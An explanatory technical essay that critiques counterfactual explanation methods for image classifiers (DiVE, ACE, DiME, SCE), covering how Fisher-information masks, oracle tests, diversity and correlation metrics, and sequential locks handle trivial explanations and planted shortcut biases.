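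Under either mask, the number of explanations also determines how many factors each chunk contains. Rodríguez and colleagues tried between 2 and 15 explanations, so the chunks ranged from 64 factors down to about 8. If a smile takes up 12 factors, a chunk of 8 can't hold them all, and the rest end up further down the list, where an explanation can still use them. A chunk of 64 would probably cover the smile, but it could easily cover the lipstick as well.

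At the bottom of the list, the problem is that some factors may be unused. According to the supplement, when a VAE has more factors than it needs, the encoder's distribution for the extra ones becomes the same as the prior. They then contain no information about the picture, and a decoder that has learned to ignore them will draw the same face whatever their values. Their slopes would be close to zero, so they would collect in the last chunk, and an explanation that could change only that chunk would be unlikely to change the prediction.

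### Grouping factors with spectral clustering

DiVE-Fisher treats each factor separately, so it can put the factors that encode a smile in different chunks. DiVE-FisherSpectral uses the whole matrix F, which is meant to keep related factors together. It produced the most non-trivial explanations in the paper's tests.

Spectral clustering treats the factors as points in a network and the entries of F as the strengths of the connections between them. It uses the leading eigenvectors of F, the directions that F stretches without turning, to split the network into groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. Each group gets a mask mᵢ, a list of 128 zeros and ones, and DiVE multiplies the edit εᵢ by the mask so that only factors in that group can change. No two groups share a factor, so the edits are diverse without the diversity loss.

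The groups aren't labeled with attributes such as "smile". The method returns one explanation for each group, including whichever group contains the target attribute, and the developer has to sort them. Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate this with a bald man and a classifier that detects baldness. All four explanations change the classifier's prediction, but the man is still bald in only two of them, so the other two are trivial.

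Whether the groups correspond to features such as smiles and make-up depends on what the off-diagonal entries of F measure. In the four-feature example, the complete matrix is:

| | Mouth | Teeth | Lipstick | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouth** | 0.945 | 0.630 | 0.315 | 0.157 |
| **Teeth** | 0.630 | 0.420 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| **Lipstick** | 0.315 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| **Hair** | 0.157 | 0.105 | 0.052 | 0.026 |

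Each row is a multiple of every other row, so the matrix has rank one. Each entry is the product of two weights and 0.105. The mouth and teeth have the strongest connection because they have the largest weights, and the matrix contains no other information about which features belong together. If the lipstick had a weight of 2, the same as the teeth, their rows would be identical, and there would be no basis in F for grouping the teeth with the mouth and the lipstick with the hair.

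The same is true of any classifier whose score is a linear function of the latent factors, however many pictures are averaged. Its gradient is the same for every face, so averaging changes only the scalar multiplying ggᵀ. Only one eigenvector has an eigenvalue above zero, and the size of each of its entries reflects the size of the corresponding factor's weight. Clustering can at best separate strong factors from weak ones, which DiVE-Fisher already does by sorting.

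Information about groups has to come from differences between pictures. Suppose the classifier responds to the mouth and teeth in front-view photographs, with a gradient of (3, 2, 0, 0), and to the lipstick and hair in side-view photographs, with a gradient of (0, 0, 1, 0.5). If the two kinds of photograph are equally common and p is 0.119 for all of them, the entry for mouth and teeth is 0.315, the entry for lipstick and hair is 0.026, and every entry that links one pair to the other is zero. Spectral clustering could then separate mouth and teeth from lipstick and hair.

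But this works only because the classifier happens to use the parts of the smile together. If it used the mouth and lipstick in front views, with a gradient of (3, 0, 1, 0), and the teeth and hair in side views, with a gradient of (0, 2, 0, 0.5), clustering would group the mouth with the lipstick and the teeth with the hair. The smallest edit in each group would again change part of the smile.

F doesn't quite measure which factors "interact with each other" when they change the prediction, although Rodríguez and colleagues describe it as an estimate of this. In the linear example, every entry of F is above zero even though each feature adds to the score independently of the others. In the earlier make-up classifier, whose score is 4·max(lipstick, eyeshadow) − 2, the effect of the lipstick depends entirely on the eyeshadow. But unless the two are exactly equal, only the larger has a slope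 above zero, so the product of their slopes is zero. The method would therefore find no connection between two features that can replace each other. It could put them in separate groups, and then no explanation could erase both at once.

F can also have negative entries, because raising one factor may increase the score while raising another reduces it, but spectral clustering normally requires connection strengths of zero or more. Taking absolute values would be one solution, but neither the main text nor the pseudocode includes a step for this.

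### One picture or many?

The formula for F averages over many pictures, but the pseudocode computes F from only the code of the picture being explained. This matters a great deal for spectral clustering, because a single code gives only one gradient, g. F then equals p(1 − p) · ggᵀ, which has rank one for any two-class model, even a large and highly non-linear network. Drawing several codes from the encoder's distribution for the same picture would help only to the extent that the gradient varies among very similar faces.

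More generally, the rank of F can't be higher than the number of gradients in the average. A 128-by-128 matrix needs at least 128 linearly independent gradients to reach full rank.

Averaging over many pictures also has a drawback. The watermark experiment by Delzer and Bender showed that the dominant feature can differ between pictures, so an average ranking may mask the wrong factors for a given face. If a classifier relies on the mouth for most people but on glasses for one man, an averaged F masks the mouth, and his explanation can still use the glasses, the feature that dominates his prediction. A ranking based on his picture alone would mask the glasses but couldn't support the clustering. A possible compromise is to group the factors with the averaged matrix and rank the groups with the matrix for the single picture.

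### When the target attribute leaks past the mask

A mask applies to latent factors, so it holds the smile fixed only if no other factor changes the smile. Suppose the hair factor is slightly entangled, so that raising it by 1 lightens the hair by 1 and turns the mouth up by 0.2. The hair factor's effect on the score is then 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1, and more than half of that (0.6) comes from the mouth.

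If DiVE masks the mouth and teeth factors, the search is left with hair and lipstick. Reaching the boundary takes a change of 2.0 in the lipstick factor but only about 1.8 in the hair factor, so the search changes the hair. The resulting picture has much lighter hair and a mouth turned up by 0.36, a little over half the change that would flip the prediction by itself. A developer would probably conclude that the classifier has a strong bias towards light hair, although hair has the smallest true weight of the four features.

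The leak also determines which factor the search selects. Without it, hair would have needed a change of 4.0, and the search would have selected lipstick instead. Once the smile factor is masked, the search for a small edit favours whichever remaining factor still contains some of the smile.

Rodríguez and colleagues state that DiVE relies on a properly disentangled code. They expect heavy entanglement to prevent the method from producing sparse explanations, and slight entanglement to make explanations only a little harder to interpret. This may be fair for sparsity, but it seems too optimistic for triviality. In the example, the mouth has six times the weight of the hair, so even a small movement of the mouth can cause most of the change in the model's output.

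Some entanglement may be unavoidable with a β-TCVAE. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) classes it among the "fully disentangled" VAEs, which are trained to make all their factors statistically independent. But real features often aren't independent. If smiling people in the training photographs wear lipstick more often than others, a factor that tracked only smiles would be correlated with one that tracked only lipstick, which would increase the training penalty. Mixing the two features can reduce it. The correlations that give a classifier its shortcuts may therefore also make it harder for the VAE to separate the shortcut from the target attribute.

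Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that DiVE-FisherSpectral would miss some explanations even with a perfectly disentangled code. It returns only one explanation for each group, so if lipstick and hair are in the same group, the explanation may show just the lipstick. They suggest using more groups or generating more explanations within each group. More groups would separate the lipstick from the hair, but could also split the smile across several groups.

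They also suggest that the search could work directly on tabular data, using columns instead of latent factors and needing no VAE. This would remove the leak through the decoder, but the method would need further work to handle categorical columns.

Improving the code would not test DiVE's assumption that the most influential factors belong to the target attribute. F depends only on the classifier's outputs and the generative model, so a high value on its diagonal could equally come from a factor that encodes a mouth or one that encodes a watermark.

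## Measuring whether an explanation is non-trivial

DiVE's masks work if its explanations change the prediction without changing the target attribute. People could check the attribute in each edited face, but Rodríguez and colleagues ran 256 trials with different settings and random seeds, which would have taken human judges a long time. They used an oracle instead and had people judge a smaller sample.

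### The oracle test

The oracle is a network trained first to recognise people in VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs, and then to detect CelebA's attributes. An explanation succeeds if it changes the classifier's prediction but not the oracle's. If an explanation adds lipstick to an unsmiling woman's face, for instance, the classifier might switch to "smiling" while the oracle still predicts "not smiling". The test separately measures how close the edited face is to the original by comparing the oracle's internal features for the two pictures.

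Rodríguez and colleagues chose this oracle because it had been trained on a different task with about ten times as much data, which made it less likely to share the classifier's biases.

The rule the researchers applied differs slightly from the idea. They count a success whenever the classifier and the oracle disagree about the edited picture, and they don't compare the oracle's answers before and after the edit. This makes no difference if both models classified the original correctly. But the classifier misclassified half of the benchmark's original pictures, because the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.

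Suppose a classifier misses a woman's smile because she is wearing sunglasses. An explanation that removes the sunglasses corrects the prediction without changing the smile, so it is non-trivial. Rodríguez and colleagues use a similar case to show what a good explanation can do. But the classifier and the oracle now both predict "smiling", so the rule counts the explanation as a failure. It would count an edit as a success if the edit erased her smile and still made the classifier predict "smiling". Comparing the oracle's predictions before and after the edit would fix this.

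### Results for "Young"

The clearest figures come from a classifier trained on CelebA's "Young" label. The table also gives the average number of attributes that changed according to the oracle.

| Method | How it searches | Non-trivial | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | Trains a generator for the classifier | 5.12% | 3.74 |
| xGEM+ | xGEM's search, with DiVE's network architecture | 18.56% | 6.92 |
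| xGEM++ | The same, with a β-TCVAE | 34.62% | 6.70 |
| DiVE | Several edits at once, no mask | 43.51% | 4.81 |
| DiVE-Fisher | Masks from the diagonal of F | 42.99% | 4.82 |
| DiVE-FisherSpectral | Masks from clusters of factors | 51.07% | 4.58 |

The non-trivial share rises by 32.5 percentage points from xGEM+ to DiVE-FisherSpectral, and most of that gain comes before any masking. The more disentangled code adds 16.1 points, DiVE's unmasked search adds 8.9, and the clustered masks add 7.6.

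DiVE-Fisher, with its diagonal mask, scores half a point below plain DiVE here, a difference too small to interpret without error bars. In the larger benchmark, which averages over many settings, Rodríguez and colleagues found that DiVE-Fisher beat both plain DiVE and a version with random masks. They write that the "Young" results lead to the same conclusions, but those results don't show a benefit from the diagonal mask. The "Young" comparison also leaves out random masks, so we can't tell whether the clustered version gained from the Fisher information or just from dividing up the code.

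These percentages count only explanations that changed the prediction, and DiVE may often fail to produce one. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) reran DiVE on a smile classifier in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, and it changed the prediction for only 44.6% of faces. If 43.5% of those explanations were non-trivial, as for "Young", about one attempt in five would give the developer something new.

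Running the search for 100 steps instead of 20 raised the flip rate to 92%, but the edited faces resembled the originals less. A face-recognition network matched 73.4% of them to the right person, compared with the 97.3% that Rodríguez and colleagues reported. The 20-step limit therefore seems to have made DiVE look better at preserving identity, partly because it left out the faces that were hardest to change.

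### Letters and fonts

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether DiVE's image generator can learn from different data than the classifier. They used Synbols, a program that draws characters, to make 100,000 small black-and-white pictures of 48 Latin characters in more than 1,000 fonts. The generator learned from 32 of the characters, and DiVE then explained a classifier of the other 16.

The researchers gave the classifier a shortcut by assigning each of the 16 characters its own group of similar-looking fonts. The character í, for example, came in very thin fonts, so the classifier could learn to predict "í" from thin strokes. To form the groups, they trained a network to recognise fonts and clustered the fonts by the network's internal features.

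As with faces in the larger benchmark, DiVE beat xGEM+, and the two versions that use Fisher information did best. This supports the claim that the generator doesn't need to be trained on the classifier's own classes. But the researchers divided the data by character, not by font, so the generator's training data probably included the relevant font styles on other letters. The experiment doesn't test the harder case, in which a hospital tag or watermark appears nowhere in the generator's training data.

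Here the researchers knew what the shortcut was, so they could have measured how often an explanation changed the font. Instead they again counted disagreements with an oracle.

### What people saw

For the human study, Rodríguez and colleagues took four CelebA photographs for each attribute, 160 in all, and generated counterfactuals with five methods. Twenty people from different countries looked at the edited pictures that had changed the classifier's answer and said whether the target attribute was present. An explanation counted as non-trivial if the person disagreed with the classifier.

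| Method | Non-trivial according to people | Correlation between people and oracle |
|---|---|---|
| xGEM+ | 38.37% | 0.37 |
| DiVE | 38.65% | 0.25 |
| DiVE with random masks | 38.89% | 0.24 |
| DiVE-Fisher | 40.56% | 0.17 |
| DiVE-FisherSpectral | 41.90% | 0.23 |

DiVE-FisherSpectral comes first again, but its lead over xGEM+ is 3.5 points rather than 32.5. The oracle didn't necessarily exaggerate the difference, because one experiment used a single attribute and the other a mixture. DiVE may just do unusually well on the "Young" attribute.

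The paper reports no test of the differences between methods. It also doesn't give the number of judgements, but the p-values for the correlations imply fewer than about 200 per method. With that many independent judgements, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 5 points, so all five methods could be equally good.

The correlations are statistically significant, which Rodríguez and colleagues take as support for the oracle, but they are low for a model meant to stand in for a person. A correlation of 0.37 means the oracle's answers account for about 14% of the variation in people's answers, and one of 0.17 about 3%. Edited faces can be ambiguous, so two people might not have agreed very well either. The correlation is lowest for DiVE-Fisher and highest for xGEM+. If that pattern is real, the oracle is least reliable for the kind of explanation it was meant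 to identify, although the samples are too small to be sure.

### A planted gender bias

Another way to test a method is to give the classifier a known bias and see whether the explanations reveal it. Rodríguez and colleagues repeated Singla and colleagues' comparison of an unbiased smile classifier with one trained only on smiling men and unsmiling women. An oracle again judged the gender of each edited face. These are the results for counterfactuals that moved the classifier towards "smiling":

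| Method | Judged male, biased classifier | Gender changed, biased classifier | Gender changed, unbiased classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 52% | 12% | 7% |
| xGEM+ | 94% | 29% | 13% |
| DiVE | 89% | 22% | 10% |

DiVE's explanations changed gender about twice as often for the biased classifier as for the unbiased one, so they reveal something about the bias. xGEM+ has even higher figures, but Rodríguez and colleagues point out that its pictures are lower in quality and far from the originals.

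The share of pictures in which gender changed is a better comparison than 89% against 52%, because the two methods can't have started from the same mixture of men and women. DiVE changed gender in 22% of pictures, so at least 67% of its faces must have been male before the edit. For Progressive Exaggeration, the same calculation gives at most 64%. Its gender-change figures match those Singla and colleagues had already published, so they may come from a different sample.

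Rodríguez and colleagues compare that share with a "ground truth" bias of 0.75, because a method could also exaggerate a bias. This value is the difference between the classifier's accuracy on smiling men and on smiling women, not the share of explanations that should change gender, so a perfect method could give a very different number.

For example, let a classifier's score be

s = 2·mouth + 2·male − 3

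with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. A smiling man scores 1 and gets the answer "smiling", but a smiling woman scores −1 and gets "not smiling". The accuracy gap for smiling faces is therefore 1, the largest possible. An unsmiling man also scores −1, and because his "male" value is already at its maximum, only his mouth can raise the score. The smiling woman's mouth is at its maximum, so her explanation has to change gender. In a sample with equal numbers of unsmiling men and smiling women, accurate explanations would change gender in 50% of cases, although the gap is 1. DiVE's 22% is therefore not evidence that it found less than a third of a bias of 0.75.

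The published comparison includes only plain DiVE, so it can't show whether masking the most influential factors would have made the gender bias easier to see. Gender was probably one of those factors, so masking might instead have kept the bias out of some explanations.

### Other reasons for the two models to disagree

The oracle test treats disagreement between the classifier and the oracle as a sign that the classifier relies on something other than the target attribute. But adversarial noise that exploits the classifier's weights may also change its answer and not the oracle's, while barely changing the picture. This noise would score well on every part of the test without helping the developer find out whether the classifier relies on cues such as lipstick or watermarks.

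*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) proposes an oracle score to penalise such noise. The score is the reverse of DiVE's test, as it measures the percentage of counterfactuals on which the classifier and the oracle agree. The paper compares three methods on a classifier that detects make-up in CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA. A method based on an invertible generative model scored 89.9%, and a simple gradient search scored 82.8%. A search guided by an autoencoder scored only 32.8%, and its edits behaved much like adversarial examples.

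DiVE's rule would turn these scores into non-trivial shares of about 10%, 17% and 67%, with the highest share going to the method with the least realistic pictures. The agreement score has the opposite defect, because it would give a perfect score to a method that always edits the make-up and a lower score to one that exposed a real shortcut.

Such noise is less likely with DiVE's decoder than with a search over pixels, but it is still possible. According to Bender and colleagues, a classifier's output also varies irregularly between similar realistic images, and a search for a small change can exploit this.

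Blur might also cause disagreements, because a VAE loses fine detail and one model may still detect a faint smile that the other misses. But the "Young" results suggest that poor image quality wasn't the main reason for DiVE's score. DiVE scored 33.8 on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a network's features for two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. xGEM+ had worse pictures, with an FID of 59.5, but a smaller share of non-trivial explanations.

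The oracle's own mistakes can also inflate the score. If a method produced only trivial explanations but the oracle misread 10% of the edited faces, the method would appear to be 10% non-trivial, twice the score of Progressive Exaggeration. Hvilshøj and colleagues warn that an oracle score may reveal more about the oracle than about the classifier.

The test can also miss a real bias if the oracle shares it. Jeanneret and colleagues, who used DiVE's published code, describe adapting the VGGFace2 network to CelebA's labels. Many of those labels are correlated, so the oracle may learn some of the classifier's shortcuts. If both models associate lipstick with smiling, adding lipstick changes both predictions, and the test counts the explanation as trivial.

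Using several oracles can show how much a result depends on the choice of oracle. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) re-scored every counterfactual with six independently trained models. The ranking of methods hardly changed, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.949, where 1 means an identical order. This suggests that errors peculiar to one oracle had little effect on the ranking, but the six models would also agree if they had all learned the same shortcut.

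### Counting the attributes that change

A researcher can use an oracle to predict all forty of CelebA's labels, not only the target attribute. The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC), which appears in the "Young" results above, is the average number of the oracle's yes/no predictions that switch. Researchers usually treat a low MNAC as good because it indicates a sparse explanation.

Jeanneret and colleagues argue that a low number of changed attributes can be misleading when the goal is to find biases. A method that also reveals the features a classifier associates with smiling gets a higher count than one that edits only the smile, but it is more useful. Progressive Exaggeration, for example, changes the fewest attributes for "Young" but has by far the smallest share of non-trivial explanations.

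They also consider the planted gender bias too extreme to represent real data, where many attributes are partly correlated. Their alternative, correlation difference (CD), compares the correlations in the explanations with those in the dataset's labels. For each picture x and attribute a, they calculate

δₐ(x) = Oₐ(M(x)) − Oₐ(x)

where M(x) is the edited picture and Oₐ is the oracle's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The result is 1 if the edit added the attribute, −1 if it removed it and 0 otherwise. They then correlate the changes in each attribute with the changes in the target attribute q, and add up the differences from the label correlations:

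CD = Σₐ | c(q, a) − c_M(q, a) |

Here c is the correlation between labels and c_M the correlation between changes in the explanations. If the labels for smiling and lipstick have a correlation of 0.2 and their changes have a correlation of 0.9, lipstick adds 0.7 to the total, and a lower total is better.

Jeanneret and colleagues used CD to compare DiVE, run for 100 steps, with their own method, DiME. DiME uses a classifier's gradients to steer the output of a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic pictures. On the smile classifier, the two methods had almost the same CD scores, 2.30 for DiME and 2.36 for DiVE, even though DiME changed fewer attributes (3.72 versus 4.63).

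CD corrects the preference for explanations that change only one thing, but it compares explanations with correlations in the dataset rather than with what the classifier uses. Smiling and lipstick may be correlated in CelebA even if a particular classifier ignores lipstick. An accurate explanation of that classifier would not change the lipstick, and would get a worse score as a result. A generative model that has learned to draw smiling people with lipstick would get a better score whatever the classifier uses.

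*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) provides some evidence of this. Its method, ACE, starts with an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the attack's changes visible and realistic. Passing the first version of each smile explanation through the diffusion model improved CD from 3.05 to 1.68 but barely affected the number of attributes changed, which went from 3.48 to 3.43. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that the generative model can capture the dependencies between attributes. Capturing them may make the faces more plausible, but it doesn't provide information about the classifier.

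CD also cannot be computed for a method that produces only non-trivial explanations. If every explanation leaves the smile unchanged, δ for "smiling" is zero for every picture, and correlation with a constant is undefined.

Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the Label Variation Score, which gives developers a score for each label instead of one combined number, so they can decide which changes are suspicious. A separate oracle for each label gives a probability before and after the edit, and the score measures how far apart the two are. It can detect a face becoming slightly more "attractive" even if the yes/no answer stays the same. But the score misses changes in anything without a label, such as a watermark.

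### Realism and closeness

Researchers often calculate FID between a set of photographs and the counterfactuals made from them. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that most pixels haven't changed, so the two sets are bound to look alike. They instead split the data in half and compare the counterfactuals made from one half with the photographs in the other. For ACE's smile explanations on CelebA-HQ, this worsened the score from 3.21 to 20.2, which suggests that most of the apparent realism came from reusing the originals.

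They made a similar fix to the usual identity test, which checks whether a face-recognition network's similarity score exceeds 0.5. Almost every method passes this test, with pass rates on CelebA smiles of 98.3% for DiME and 99.9% for ACE. The average similarity separates the methods better, at 0.73 for DiME and 0.87 for ACE. Neither fix helps detect trivial explanations.

### Checking the change in a copy of the model

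Bender and colleagues train a copy of the classifier to separate adversarial noise from features the classifier really uses. The copy starts from different random weights and learns to imitate the original. They then check how many counterfactuals also change the copy's answer. Noise that exploits the original's particular weights should mostly fail on the copy, but making a watermark bolder should change both answers, because the copy has also learned the original's biases.

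On an ordinary smile classifier, 91% of DiME's successful counterfactuals also worked on the copy. When the researchers added a copyright tag correlated with smiling, only 12.4% did. DiME's nominal flip rate in the second case was 88.5%, so that rate alone would not have shown the problem.

A developer can't use a copy of the model to distinguish a trivial explanation from a non-trivial one, because widening a smile should change the copy's answer too. An oracle could help make that distinction, and a developer who used both the copy and the oracle would have four possible results to interpret.

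| | The oracle's answer changes | The oracle's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The copy's answer changes** | Probably a trivial explanation, unless the oracle shares the classifier's shortcut | The best candidate for a real bias |
| **The copy's answer stays the same** | The target attribute probably changed, but the effect on the classifier may be fragile | Probably adversarial noise |

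The original DiVE test combines the two cells on the right. Even with a copy, some errors would remain, because adversarial noise sometimes transfers between networks and a copy might not learn a weak secondary feature.

### Trying the explanation on a real face

Jeanneret and colleagues also tested two of ACE's findings without a generator or an oracle. While browsing counterfactuals for a CelebA-HQ age classifier, they noticed that many faces that changed from "young" to "old" were frowning. They then photographed one person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the frown changed the classifier's answer from "young" to "old".

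The counterfactuals suggested that the smile classifier treated high cheekbones and red cheeks as evidence of a smile. The researchers photographed someone with high cheekbones who wasn't smiling, and the classifier labeled the photo "smiling". Red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence.

The frown is a good example of a non-trivial finding, because frowning doesn't make anyone older. The cheekbones are more closely related to the target attribute, smiling, because smiling lifts the cheeks. But a person can have high cheekbones without smiling, so the classifier's answer was still a mistake. The make-up is the easiest of the three to interpret, because the researchers could add it without changing the person's expression.

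These were demonstrations with individual faces, chosen after looking through the explanations, so they don't show how often ACE finds a real weakness or how many people the classifier would misjudge. But a photograph of a real frown can't contain noise that an explanation method added to fool the classifier, and anyone can tell without an oracle whether the person photographed has aged.

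## Barring each explanation from repeating the last

DiVE computes its masks before it produces any explanation, using the classifier's gradients to estimate which latent factors belong to the smile. A sequential method doesn't need that estimate. It runs an ordinary search, reports the result, and then searches again with a lock, a constraint that prevents the new explanation from changing what an earlier one changed.

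In the four-feature smile classifier, the first search would turn up the corners of the mouth, the second would show more of the teeth, and the third, with both of those features locked, would add lipstick. A lock covers every factor the previous explanation used. DiVE's main-text mask works in chunks instead, and it gives the same edits here only because each chunk happens to hold one feature.

The idea is older than its use on images. According to Bender and colleagues, *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) stopped a method for linear models of tabular data from changing the same feature in two explanations. A 2023 review, *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, attributes a looser rule to Russell, under which one explanation may raise a feature and another may lower it. For a linear model with numerical features, the two rules have nearly the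 same effect. If turning up the mouth moves a face towards "smiling", turning it down moves the face away, so the second search has to change something else under either rule.

Lang and colleagues (2021) set aside images instead of features. AttFind, the search procedure in their StylEx method, picks the factor that explains the most decisions in a set of images, removes the images it explains, and looks for the next factor among the rest. But if a wider smile changes the prediction for every face, no faces remain and the search never finds the effect of lipstick. Locking features avoids this problem because the same face goes through the search again.

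### How the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer works

Bender and colleagues built the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) around a lock and three other mechanisms.

SCE uses a diffusion model to keep the pictures realistic. It adds noise to the current picture, has the diffusion model remove the noise over several steps, and scores the result. It then traces the gradient of the score back through all those steps, which suppresses unrealistic changes.

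Realism alone doesn't prevent the search from exploiting small irregularities in the classifier, so SCE also trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, describe the training in more detail for a later version of the method. The copy learns from blends of two pictures, with the labels blended in the same proportion. It also learns from softened labels, which discourage extreme scores, and from pictures with small disturbances chosen to mislead it. For a picture in the positive class, each step of the search is

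z ← z − γ · ∇f̂(d(…d(z + ε)))

where z is the current picture, ε is the noise, d is one denoising step, f̂ is the smooth copy and γ is the step size. The search ends when the original classifier's score, not the copy's, falls below a threshold.

The next mechanism keeps the changes sparse. A penalty discourages large total changes, and a repainting function restores parts of the picture to their original pixels. SCE repaints at every step, so the whole search is limited to pictures with sparse changes. ACE repaints only at the end, when restoring a region can undo other good properties of the explanation.

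The lock works in both latent and pixel space. In latent space, a new explanation may only move in directions that differ from the earlier ones. In pixel space, repainting restores the regions that earlier explanations changed. Zeid and Bender write the pixel lock for their version as a running total:

Cₖ = Σ_{j<k} Ψ(xⱼ, x)

Here x is the original, xⱼ is the j-th explanation, and Ψ is the absolute difference between them at each pixel, slightly blurred. The lock should cover every pixel where the total of these differences reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the first explanation changed one pixel on the mouth by 0.40 and one on the cheek by 0.05. The second explanation can't change the mouth pixel but can still change the cheek pixel. If it changes the cheek pixel by 0.12, the total there reaches 0.17, and the third explanation can't change that pixel either.

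The paper prints the inequality reversed. With the mask as printed, its repainting formula would restore everything except the regions that earlier explanations had changed, but locking those regions requires restoring only them.

Bender and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. The previous explanation removed the bow tie, so the current one has to keep it. It could remove the hat, the background or both, but the sparsity mechanism limits it to the hat. A third search would have only the background left to remove.

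After explaining a whole dataset, SCE groups the changes by their direction in latent space and averages the directions in each group. It puts the group with the largest average first and orders each picture's explanations the same way. This may not rank features by influence, because a weak feature needs a larger change to flip a prediction. In the four-feature example, the lipstick, at 2.00, would come before the mouth, at 0.67. If SCE first scales all the changes to the same length, the ranking instead measures how similar the directions in each group are. The paper doesn't specify whether SCE does this, so a developer who wants the strongest cue first should also keep the order in which the search found the explanations.

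### What the lock found in faces

To measure diversity, Bender and colleagues generate two explanations for each picture and use a separate network to score forty CelebA attributes before and after each edit. The diversity score is 1 minus the cosine between the two sets of changes, as a percentage. It is 0 if both edits change the same attributes in the same proportions, and 100 if the two sets of changes are at right angles. These are the results for a smile classifier, including FastDiME, a faster successor to DiME:

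| Method | Flip rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99% | 19.2 |
| DiME | 100% | 42.4 |
| FastDiME | 100% | 38.8 |
| SCE | 81% | 72.9 |

The other three methods rely on randomness for variety. SCE's flip rate may be lower because the lock keeps a second explanation from using the strongest cue. But on a classifier of blond hair, SCE flipped 91% of predictions, compared with 51% for ACE, and still had the most diverse explanations. Zeid and Bender report almost the same diversity scores for smiles, with 74.2 for SCE, but Bender co-wrote both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

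A high score doesn't mean either explanation is non-trivial. As with DiVE's diversity loss, two changes to the smile can score well, and so can two changes that no real face would show, so the pictures are more informative than the score.

For one smiling face, SCE produced two explanations: one covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other outlined the face in black. The make-up hides the mouth, so this edit may change the target attribute too. The outline leaves the smile alone, but people don't have black outlines, and it's hard to say what bias a developer should look for. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, later ran SCE on a classifier of blond hair and found that it often flipped predictions with masks and textures that no longer looked like parts of a face. The black outline may be another example.

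The original results for blond hair are more useful. One explanation changed the hair colour, and another altered features that distinguish men from women. The second is non-trivial and points to a specific bias that a developer could check. Zeid and Bender's explanations linked blue eyes to blond hair, a subtler cue that they found by working with face images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. FastDiME, which was limited to a lower resolution, did not find it.

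### When the strongest cue is the bias

Masking the most influential factors can hide the bias if the dominant feature is a shortcut, as with the watermark classifier. Bender and colleagues planted shortcuts in three datasets where this could happen.

- *Square* contains artificial pictures of a square on a plain background. The label depends on whether the square is brighter than a threshold, but in the training data the brightness of the background usually gives the same answer. The background covers more pixels and doesn't move around, so the classifier learns to rely on it.
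- The second dataset adds a copyright tag to CelebA faces, and the tag's presence is correlated with smiling.
- *Camelyon17* contains microscope pictures of tissue. In the version for this experiment, all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the cancer.

A toy version of the Square classifier has the score

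s = 4·background + 1·square − 2.5

with both brightness values between 0 and 1. A picture with a background of 0.5 and a square of 0 scores −0.5. The smallest edit brightens the background by 0.125. If a mask holds the background fixed, the search has to brighten the square by 0.5 instead, which takes it to 0.5. If 0.5 is also the threshold for the label, this is exactly where a correct classifier would change its answer. The masked explanation would make a badly biased classifier look perfect.

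DiVE can still reveal a model's bias toward the background, because it returns a set of explanations, and one of them can use the most influential factors. A developer would miss the bias only by discarding that explanation as trivial or by using a method that masks the strongest cue every time.

Reporting the explanations in order avoids the mistake. For the Square classifier, the developer sees the background change first and knows that something is wrong. For an ordinary smile classifier, the first explanation is a wider smile, and the lock then stops later explanations from repeating it. The procedure is the same in both cases, so the developer doesn't need to know beforehand whether the dominant feature is the target attribute or a shortcut. The developer still has to judge each explanation, but only after seeing it.

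### Do the methods find the dominant feature?

An ordered report works best if the search finds the strongest cue first. Bender and colleagues test whether it does with the dominant rate. This is the share of explanations that change the dominant feature, divided by the share of the classifier's decisions that the feature dominates. If a classifier follows the background in 80% of the pictures where background and square disagree, and 60% of the explanations change the background, the dominant rate is 60/80, or 75%.

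This measure can reward explanations that DiVE's oracle test penalises. For an ordinary smile classifier, widening the smile changes the dominant feature, which raises the dominant rate, but the oracle test counts that change as a failure. The same explanation can't do well on both tests unless the dominant feature is a shortcut.

| Method | Dominant rate, Square | Dominant rate, Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
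| ACE | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DiME | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| FastDiME | 7.4% | 64.5% |
| SCE | 103.9% | 64.8% |

On Square, all the methods except SCE usually missed the background, so explanation methods don't always return the strongest cue. ACE's figure is particularly uncertain because ACE flipped only 3.4% of the predictions. SCE's rate above 100% means its explanations changed the background slightly more often than the classifier relied on it. On the faces with a copyright tag, the methods differed much less, with rates from 70.0% to 86.6% for the same type of classifier.

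One possible reason for the misses is that the background covers far more pixels than the square. In a 64-by-64-pixel picture with an 8-by-8 square, for example, the square has 64 pixels and the background has 4,032. Brightening the background therefore takes 63 times as much total pixel change as brightening the square by the same amount. The background has only four times the square's weight in the toy formula, so a search that penalises pixel changes would choose the square. Bender and colleagues designed the dataset partly to expose this preference for small features.

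Pixel count can't be the whole explanation, because removing SCE's sparsity mechanism lowered its dominant rate on Square to 25.8%. Bender and colleagues also suggest that the other methods get stuck where the classifier's score hardly changes, or where every small step makes the score worse. Smoothing is meant to prevent this, and without it SCE flipped only 2% of the predictions.

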